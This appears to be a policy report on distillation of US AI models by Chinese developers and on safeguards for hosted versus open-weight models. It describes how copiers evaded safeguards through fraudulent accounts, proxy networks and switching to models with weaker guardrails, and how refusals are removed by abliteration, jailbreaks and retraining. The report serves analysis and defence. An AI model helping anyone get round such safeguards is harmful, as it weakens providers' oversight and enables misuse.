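The provider needs evidence specific to a developer to name it. Requests include metadata, such as a network address and details of the software that sent them. Anthropic used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and found that metadata in Moonshot's traffic matched the public profiles of senior staff. It checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's published product plans. MiniMax had not yet released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax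 redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Other companies sometimes saw the same operators on their own platforms. Their agreement is strong evidence if they identified the operators independently. It is weaker if one company had sent another a list of suspicious addresses, because the list makes the second company more likely to suspect the same people.

OpenAI was more cautious about the July campaign. It attributed a core group of accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether one actor controlled all the activity. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI did not say how many of the users it had linked to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded. A person associated with a company may also be acting without its approval.

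Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, but outsiders lack the metadata to check them. Faking another company's details convincingly over months and millions of requests would be possible but expensive, and it is hard to see who would gain enough to try.

### Proxy networks and purchased conversations

Per-account request limits do little against a copier with thousands of accounts. Dividing the reported requests by the number of accounts and days gives a rough estimate of each account's average daily requests.

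| Activity | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak (nearly 3 million requests a day) | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relayed customers, over ten days | About 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | About 2 |

A limit of 100 requests a day per account would have forced Alibaba to use about 30,000 accounts at its peak. It would have had almost no effect on the others. A provider that set the limit low enough to stop them would lose many honest customers first, because a programmer using an AI tool can easily send more than 13 requests a day.

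Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated traffic. Companies distilling a model can also reach it through several routes, so each provider or cloud company sees only part of the campaign. In July the White House accused Moonshot of building an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching US models, according to the security company Aviatrix, which cites CyberScoop.

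Some developers obtain a model's outputs without querying it themselves. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors got them from applications and routing services that had recorded their users' exchanges with Claude. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes proxy operators who may also log customers' prompts and code. It warns that the underlying investigation by ChinaTalk relies largely on interviews and includes claims that nobody has independently verified.

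Checks on traffic miss these purchases because the original conversations were genuine. A provider can sometimes recognise a reseller's accounts, but it has no such warning when the seller is an application with an ordinary business contract. Anthropic probably learned of SenseTime's purchases only because SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs.

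According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect conversations for training. That inference is reasonable, although MiniMax could also have created the service to make money by reselling popular models.

### Bans and Zhipu's change of model

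OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for trying to copy its models, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. In July it took action against a related cluster of more than 15,000 users. Anthropic said in October that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and KultureGeek reports that it sometimes did so less than two hours after an operation began.

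Faster bans greatly increase the number of accounts a campaign needs. An account sending 860 requests a day would send about 70 before being banned after two hours. Sustaining Alibaba's peak for a full day would then take 12 successive sets of accounts, or 42,000 accounts instead of 3,500.

Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for schools, start-ups and security researchers, the types fraudsters had exploited most. It may ask users it finds suspicious to prove their identity. Its limit on altering earlier parts of a conversation applied at first only to new API accounts, but it covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to an Anthropic help page. This makes older accounts less valuable to resellers who want those models.

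Guardrails against misuse can also hinder copying. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, tried to collect answers about computer security from Claude Fable. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards disrupted the attempt so much that Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and to another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. They had the other company's model solve security exercises and used Opus mainly to grade the solutions.

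This is unusually direct evidence of how a copier responds to a guardrail, if Anthropic has understood the employees' reasons correctly. The safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu could still get help from an older model sold by the same company. A provider could add the stronger safeguards to its older models or withdraw those models, but either might disrupt customers who had built products on them.

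### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic had also accused Xiaomi, SenseTime and all of these firms except StepFun.

The agencies claim the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also dispute DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of the data that they say DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

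The advisory lists the US models that DeepSeek and Moonshot each allegedly copied and the skills each company wanted, but it gives no counts of requests or accounts. Some entries are puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. They may mean later updates of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released for anyone to use.

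The most serious accusation against Moonshot is that it trained Kimi K3, released in July, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's September report gives this only limited support. It mentions one distillation case involving Fable, and Zhipu's is the only campaign it describes in which a developer targeted Fable. Its account of Moonshot mainly concerns Opus. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic lacked or left out.

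Fable 5 had also been publicly available for only about 24 days when the White House made the accusation on 22 July (three days in June, then from 1 July). That might be enough time to improve a nearly finished model but not to build one from scratch.

The agencies recommend three measures. Companies should detect suspicious accounts, for example by comparing an account's usage with what the subscriber pays, since teams of developers share premium subscriptions. They should subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. They should also share information, so that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers can identify a campaign that each sees only in part. Sharing addresses this weakness, but it would also require rival companies to exchange data about customers, some of whom will have done nothing wrong.

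### Altered answers for suspected copiers

A copier whose account is banned can open another. The main advantage of altering answers instead is that the copier may not notice, and may go on paying for bad answers and train a worse model on them. This advantage disappears if the copier notices, and the agencies say that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. In laboratory experiments, altered answers also had little effect on most student models.

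Honest customers would also receive some of the bad answers. Suppose 1% of a million accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts. It would flag 9,000 copiers and 990 honest customers, so about one in ten accounts receiving bad answers would belong to an honest customer. One of those customers might put faulty code into a payment system and discover the fault weeks later.

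Relaying by Moonshot and DeepSeek makes the problem worse. Even if Anthropic correctly identified an account as Moonshot's and altered its answers, some of those answers would go to people who had paid for Kimi. These customers could be engineers or office workers in any country, and they would not know that Claude was involved. Proxy networks create a similar risk for their ordinary users.

A provider could reduce the harm by altering answers only when it has very strong evidence of copying, or by changing the style of an explanation while leaving the facts and code intact. The first option would spare most honest customers who connect directly, but not those who connect through a relay. The second would be safer for everyone but would do little to hinder a copier who wants correct code.

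### Government measures

US export controls restrict the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy, but developers can still buy answers from models running on chips in the United States. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, says that distillation is not illegal and could undercut the chip controls. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as part of a wider Chinese effort to overcome those controls, along with smuggling chips and using foreign hardware remotely.

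Anthropic argues that copying strengthens the case for chip controls, because large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips and because people unaware of the copying may wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. The first point is sound for training the student model. But if a student can learn much of what it needs from a rival's answers, chip controls alone will delay its developer less.

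A permanent order barring foreign nationals, like the one that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, would again be hard to enforce without a way to check nationality. Chinese developers who already use false identities to evade Anthropic's regional rules would have little reason to obey it.

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US models. According to Security Management, he promised to share information with US companies, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices. These steps help companies defend themselves but do not penalise copiers. Caixin Global reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June required agencies to partner with companies to protect advanced AI from malicious distillation.

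Officials then began to threaten penalties. On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable. Noqta's *White House Accuses Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic's Fable Model* (2026) describes this as the first time a senior US official had named both a Chinese developer and the model it had allegedly copied. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. US companies generally need a licence to export controlled goods to foreign organisations on the Entity List.

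As of mid-October, the government had not put any company on the list over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation on 17 November, the department referred to earlier statements, including Bessent's. The government had announced further chip restrictions the day before, but these limit a developer's computing power and do not restrict the sale of a model's answers.

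A law banning distillation would first have to define it. Caixin Global quotes a Chinese compliance specialist who thinks US companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines the practice. A law as broad as Anthropic's clause on training would also prohibit harmless products. A law against using false identities or stolen cards to collect answers would be easier to justify, but it would not apply to a developer that bought the answers from someone else.

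### The case against the accusations

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 through distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese embassy called the White House's April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's accusations in October.

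Chinese officials have also defended distillation itself. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US officials raised the collection of answers from American models. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. This position is compatible with the denials, since a government can reject a particular accusation and still think much of the alleged conduct is legitimate.

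Ritwik Gupta of the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters in January 2025 that many start-ups and universities use the answers of commercial models to improve their own. He said he would not be surprised if DeepSeek had done the same, and he thought distillation would be hard to stop. His point weakens the suggestion that Chinese developers invented a new kind of misconduct, though a university using its own account differs from a company using thousands of stolen or false identities.

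US companies disagree about how the government should respond. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed it to act, but on 24 July Nvidia published a letter urging the government not to confuse legitimate development with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. According to Caixin Global, the signatories called distillation essential for evaluating and improving models and preferred targeted legal and commercial remedies to sweeping restrictions. Meta then released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and openly described its use of distillation in training.

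Each company's position fits its commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that copies could replace, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model and Hugging Face distributes open models. Both arguments can still be correct. A rule could allow developers to distil with permission but ban the use of fraudulent accounts, and the Nvidia letter does not appear to object to that.

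Critics also accuse the providers of inconsistency for training their own models on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) discusses Anthropic's complaint alongside a lawsuit in which authors alleged that the company had downloaded books in bulk from pirate libraries. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

Anthropic could reply that a copier breaks a contract, gains access by fraud and builds a direct substitute for the product. The authors could answer that downloading pirated books was no more honest, and that a chatbot can also compete with a writer. The charge of inconsistency is therefore a good reason to doubt claims based purely on ownership. It is less relevant to whether a student model without safeguards would be dangerous, because that does not depend on how the teacher model's developer behaved.

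### How much the students gained

Reuters, as well as the providers, has found evidence that Chinese developers use American models' answers for training. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which described researchers using US models to produce answers and code, companies building software to automate the work, and specialist workers preparing the material. The documents show that the practice is widespread, but they do not confirm every covert campaign that Anthropic describes.

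Besides traffic data, Anthropic also has evidence of what some of the accused companies meant to do with Claude's answers, because they used Claude to build or run parts of their training systems. It says that Alibaba used the collected reasoning for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. This claim does not show how much the reasoning improved those models.

EconoTimes points out that neither Anthropic's disclosures nor the agencies' advisory quantifies the role of distillation in China's AI sector. Anthropic says its research found that student models improved significantly at coding, reasoning and tool use after training on fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also reports that a student could gain dangerous abilities in biology or computer security from answers that contained little about either. The September report gives no scores for these experiments, so readers cannot tell how large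 the gains were. Readers also cannot tell how similar the students were to Qwen or Kimi.

The number of exchanges in a distillation campaign is a poor guide to the quality of the resulting model. According to AI-assisted notes by ziyunli, a weak source, MiniMax ran by far the largest campaign in Anthropic's February report, yet its M2.5 model ranked only 74th on Arena, where users vote on models' answers. Moonshot had about a quarter as many exchanges and produced a model that was competitive on difficult reasoning tests. This comparison does not show that copying was useless, because the two models differed in size and training, and MiniMax's might have been worse without Claude's answers.

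The companies' behaviour suggests that they valued the data. Alibaba, for example, maintained thousands of accounts and sent 151 million requests. But it also used Claude as an assistant, and it may have misjudged how much the answers contributed to training. More valuable data also does not always produce a better model. OKDIARIO reports that in OpenAI's study of reasoning traces, student models trained only on visible content ended up performing better at all but the highest amount of computation tested.

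Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 months if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that Moonshot depends heavily on its own training, but does not rule out a large contribution from Claude.

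The best way to measure the effect of distillation would be to compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the American models' answers and one without. Only the accused companies could run that comparison, and they have little reason to publish it. A change in access could offer indirect evidence. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios's argument that abilities built on distillation may not last as detection improves. If Anthropic really has cut the extraction of reasoning by 90 to 99%, developers who relied on it should start to fall behind.

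The chip restrictions will make any such decline hard to interpret. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the U.S. government and American developers tightening access to chips and models at the same time. If the next Kimi or Qwen model is late, the cause could be a shortage of chips, a shortage of American models' answers to train on, or both.

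## Open-weight models and the limits of guarding one system

Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba have released many of their models as open weights. If a student model gains a dangerous ability from an American teacher and its developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the student without an account. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes weights permanently gives up the ability to watch for misuse, control access, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model.

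| Guardrail | Hosted model | Hosted model retrained for a customer | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and bans | Work as usual | Work as usual | None, because the user needs no account |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Work as usual | Work as usual | Only if the user chooses to run them |
| Refusals | Hold unless a jailbreak succeeds | May weaken during retraining | The user can remove them |
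| Missing knowledge | The user can supply it in a prompt | The customer can also try to teach it | The user can also try to teach it |

Companies that host open-weight models for others can check accounts and run classifiers, but a user who dislikes those checks can switch to another host or download the model. Only the guardrails in the model's parameters always come with it, and refusals are the easiest of these to remove. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lists abliteration, a way of removing a model's refusals, among the methods that work on open-weight models.

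### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals can't expose a dangerous fact that the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering biology out of the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

A keyword list flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms. For the first 500 billion tokens, the researchers discarded every flagged document, which was 8.4% of all documents. For the last 50 billion, they compared two filters. The strong filter again discarded every flagged document and removed 9.4% of the total. The weak filter kept flagged documents that a small classifier classified as harmless, and removed 5.0%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

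Both filters removed a lot of harmless scientific text, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They acknowledge that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests do not detect.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge of dangerous biology with multiple-choice questions on related but less harmful topics. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without being shown the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

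They then tried to reteach the models the missing subject by training them on about 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, while safeguards added to finished models usually fail within several hundred. This is a large improvement, but the attack was small: it used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $140 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour.

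O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker's main difficulty may be finding good text rather than paying for computation. The dataset they used for the attack, together with its test questions, had cost its creators over $200,000. Their argument is reasonable for knowledge that only a few specialists have, but weaker for published knowledge, and the dataset included material from published papers.

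Filtering failed when the prompt contained the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each easy for a non-expert to answer with the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity on harmful subjects, prevented this. But no combination of defences held up when someone retrained the model and then supplied the text with the questions.

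O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is true of a single fact, but a capable model might also explain the paper to a novice or combine it with several others. The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model, because the provider could leave dangerous knowledge out of the model and keep it in a database that only vetted users can search, as a form of trusted access.

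Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge of facts than for preventing behaviour. In other experiments, models trained without toxic text did not reliably resist producing it. Filtering would probably be difficult for computer security too, because attackers use many of the same skills as ordinary programmers. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were weak by current standards and had no training in following instructions. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the remaining data.

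### Making a finished model resist retraining

Pretraining is expensive, so developers want a way to protect a model they already have. Tamper-resistant training simulates someone retraining the model, measures how much of the forbidden ability returns, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the next simulated attempt recovers less.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR. Its developers tested it against 26 retraining attacks in biology and 24 each in chemistry and computer security, most of them 500 steps long. TAR resisted more of them than earlier safeguards did. It was less reliable against methods that train only a small number of parameters and against some training settings outside the range used in its own training, so it had partly learned to resist particular attacks rather than retraining in general.

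O'Brien and colleagues cite two other teams that later found TAR held up poorly against retraining and made the model less fluent. O'Brien's team left TAR out of its own experiments because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run, so their results do not compare it directly with filtering.

Another approach, unlearning, is meant to delete knowledge from a finished model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), attackers have broken leading methods by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Ten such examples cannot teach a model dangerous biology, so the knowledge must have remained in the model after unlearning.

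An attacker may not need to retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested safeguards against abliteration and one other method that involves no training. It concluded that the safeguards made models safer by default but did not remove what the models had learned in pretraining. The paper also proposed a defence that includes abliteration in safety training, and found that this made both abliteration and retraining less successful. Since TAR did worst against attacks that its training had not included, the new defence needs testing by people who did not design it.

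These results are hard to compare because a training step can change a model a little or a lot, depending on the settings. Surviving 10,000 steps in one study is not necessarily 20 times better than surviving 500 in another. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to be a real barrier to misuse.

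A developer can test how dangerous a retrained model would be before releasing the original, instead of trying to prevent retraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires this. OpenAI did it for gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says OpenAI found that maliciously retrained versions did not reach its high capability thresholds. According to *Open Technical Problems*, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported such tests as of August 2026.

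That finding depended on gpt-oss being too weak to be very dangerous, and newer models are stronger. gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 on an index of general ability from the research organisation Epoch AI, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores about 152. A developer whose retrained model did reach a dangerous level would need to have a working safeguard or keep the parameters private.

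### Customers who retrain a hosted model

A customer can also have a hosted model retrained without holding its parameters. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses the copy through the API. A law firm might do this to teach a model its drafting style. The provider can check the examples before training, test the copy before granting access, and monitor how the customer uses it.

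Checking the examples can catch openly harmful ones, but even a low false-positive rate affects nearly every large upload. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of examples, an honest customer who uploads 10,000 has a 99% chance of at least one false flag. The provider would have to remove or review the flagged examples, because rejecting every upload that contained one would turn away nearly all its large customers.

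Retraining on harmless examples can also weaken safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, though the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. The law firm could accidentally weaken a safeguard in the same way, and nobody would find anything wrong with its files.

The provider therefore also has to test the retrained copy, for example by sending both models the same harmful requests and jailbreaks and comparing their refusals. This should reveal a general weakening of the guardrails, but it could miss a change that appears only with wording the test does not include.

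Separate classifiers are the best protection here, because the customer's training does not alter them. Activation probes are less dependable, and a provider might have to retrain them for some customers' copies, as OpenAI does for each new model.

### Comparing open-weight and hosted safeguards

In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models responded to 94% of malicious requests when testers used jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the US models, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the US models, perhaps for a different set of requests. The US models included the open-weight gpt-oss, so publishing the parameters does not by itself explain the gap. A developer can still train an open-weight model to refuse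 well, though somebody may later remove the refusals.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did better than DeepSeek's models had. CAISI ran it without extra classifiers, as someone running it on their own computers might, and tested the US models with the safeguards their customers face. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. When jailbreaks did change its answers, the new answers were often less detailed.

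But GLM-5.2 never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to develop working exploits, probably because the hacking requests stated a harmful purpose and these tasks did not. Someone planning an attack would have no reason to state that purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models.

Other open-weight models were no harder to use for hacking tests. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, mainly when asked to work out how a program functioned, but complied when asked again a few times. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks. CAISI did not remove any model's refusals in its GLM-5.2 tests, so it describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people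 could misuse the models.

These evaluations cannot show whether distillation passes a teacher model's refusals on to its student. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude, but Zhipu could have added GLM-5.2's refusals through its own training. A proper test would train copies of one starting model on a teacher's answers, keeping the refusals for some copies and removing them for others. In a small experiment described by O'Brien and colleagues, Lee and colleagues used distillation on filtered data to produce students of up to 500 million parameters that lacked a chosen ability, even after some retraining. Distillation may likewise fail to transfer refusals when the copier collects none.

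### How far open-weight models lag

An unguarded model is a good substitute for a hosted one only if it can do the same work. Evaluators usually express the difference as a lag, the time since a leading hosted model reached the same level. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind, although DeepSeek's own results suggested about 2. Also in May, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 4 months. In October, its *Open-weight models* added an estimate for computer security.

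| Evaluator and date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best available on each day | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Computer security | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
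| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer security | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's July report compares GLM-5.2 with particular US models, and the lags in the table follow from the release dates.

The evaluators disagree partly because they use different criteria for when one model has caught up with another. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent leading model that was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. The open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI had instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag would have risen to six months.

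Epoch AI says the gap may be even longer, because developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily for public tests, and US companies do not release all their best models. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often reach open-weight models through outside hosts that run them badly. Interconnects objects that CAISI and Epoch AI both use simple test setups instead of the programming tools that models train with.

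A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much less an open-weight model can do, because hosted models do not improve at a steady rate. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict when an open-weight model will match the later models.

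In July, Kimi K3 was still well short of the best US models. When UK AISI and CAISI asked it to turn 41 known flaws into exploits, it never gained full control of the target, while the best US models did in about 20 cases. The models also attempted a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11 and the best US models completed 28.5.

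Even so, Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. If the rate were 10%, someone who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model ran on a private computer, no provider would notice the failures and close the account. Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that one attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Opus models. However, the simulated network had nobody defending it, and a real company might notice the failed attempts.

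The best open-weight model changes often, and the new one often comes from a different company. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro had replaced it by April, and in June CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model. Persuading one of these companies to keep its parameters private would not leave people without an open-weight substitute for guarded models for long.

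### Whether misuse simply moves elsewhere

If a criminal whom Anthropic blocks can download a model that is just as useful, the block achieves little. How much it achieves depends on how many people switch and how well the substitute works. If a share *s* of blocked attackers switch, and the substitute lets them do a fraction *q* of the harm they would have done, the guardrail prevents

1 − *sq*

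of that harm. Suppose 80% switch. If the substitute is 90% as useful, the guardrail prevents 28% of the harm, but if it is only 30% as useful, the guardrail prevents 76%.

The evaluations give some idea of *q*, which varies greatly with the task. Writing a convincing scam message does not require a leading model, so the substitute is probably almost as good. Kimi K3 was a poor substitute in July for taking full control of a well-protected program.

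Much less is known about *s*, partly because providers cannot see where banned users go. Running a large model takes expensive hardware or a willing host, and some attackers will not go to the trouble. In the best-documented cases of switching, Zhipu moved to hosted models whose safeguards it considered weaker, and Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after hosted models refused to help it investigate an attack. Zhipu wanted training data and Hugging Face was defending itself, so neither case shows what a criminal would do.

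AISI argues that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. While only hosted models have a new ability, a provider can offer it to vetted defenders, who can then find and fix flaws before attackers get an unguarded model that can exploit them. If a software company can fix a flaw on most of its customers' machines in three months, even a four-month lag is enough. Hospital equipment that takes nine months to update would still be exposed under every estimate in the table. Defenders can use this time only once they have access, so each week a hospital's engineers wait for approval leaves them one week less to prepare.

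This argument is harder to apply to biology. AISI's estimate covers only computer security, and AISI says it should not be extended to other abilities. Preparing for a new pathogen could also take much longer than fixing software.

Hosting a model also lets its provider see misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites Anthropic's disclosure in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts and reported them. If those people had used an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider could have noticed. A guardrail that drives misuse to open-weight models can therefore make the misuse harder to investigate, even if the misuse also becomes less effective.

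In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News, they argued that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers, and that open models help people find and fix flaws. Anthropic did not sign. The argument about defenders also applies to guardrails on hosted models. If attackers can already get equivalent help elsewhere, a refusal most affects engineers who follow the rules and whose employers forbid them to use a downloaded model.

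Both arguments can be right about the same guardrail at different times. Blocking a certain kind of exploit may protect many systems at first, then mostly inconvenience engineers once a free model can write the same exploit, perhaps only months later. The provider could relax the restriction at that point. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it defended Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could find the same flaws. But a hosted model may still be easier to use or more reliable, so the provider would need to know that attackers were actually using the free model.

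To find out which argument fits a particular guardrail, researchers could choose an ability that hosted models restrict and record when an open-weight model first has it. They would count the attacks that needed the ability before and after that date, and check how many of the relevant flaws defenders had fixed by then. If attacks were rare beforehand and most of the flaws were fixed by that date, the guardrail probably gave defenders useful time. If attackers were already doing the same damage with other tools, it mainly burdened honest users. The study would need evidence from victims' systems showing which models the attackers used.
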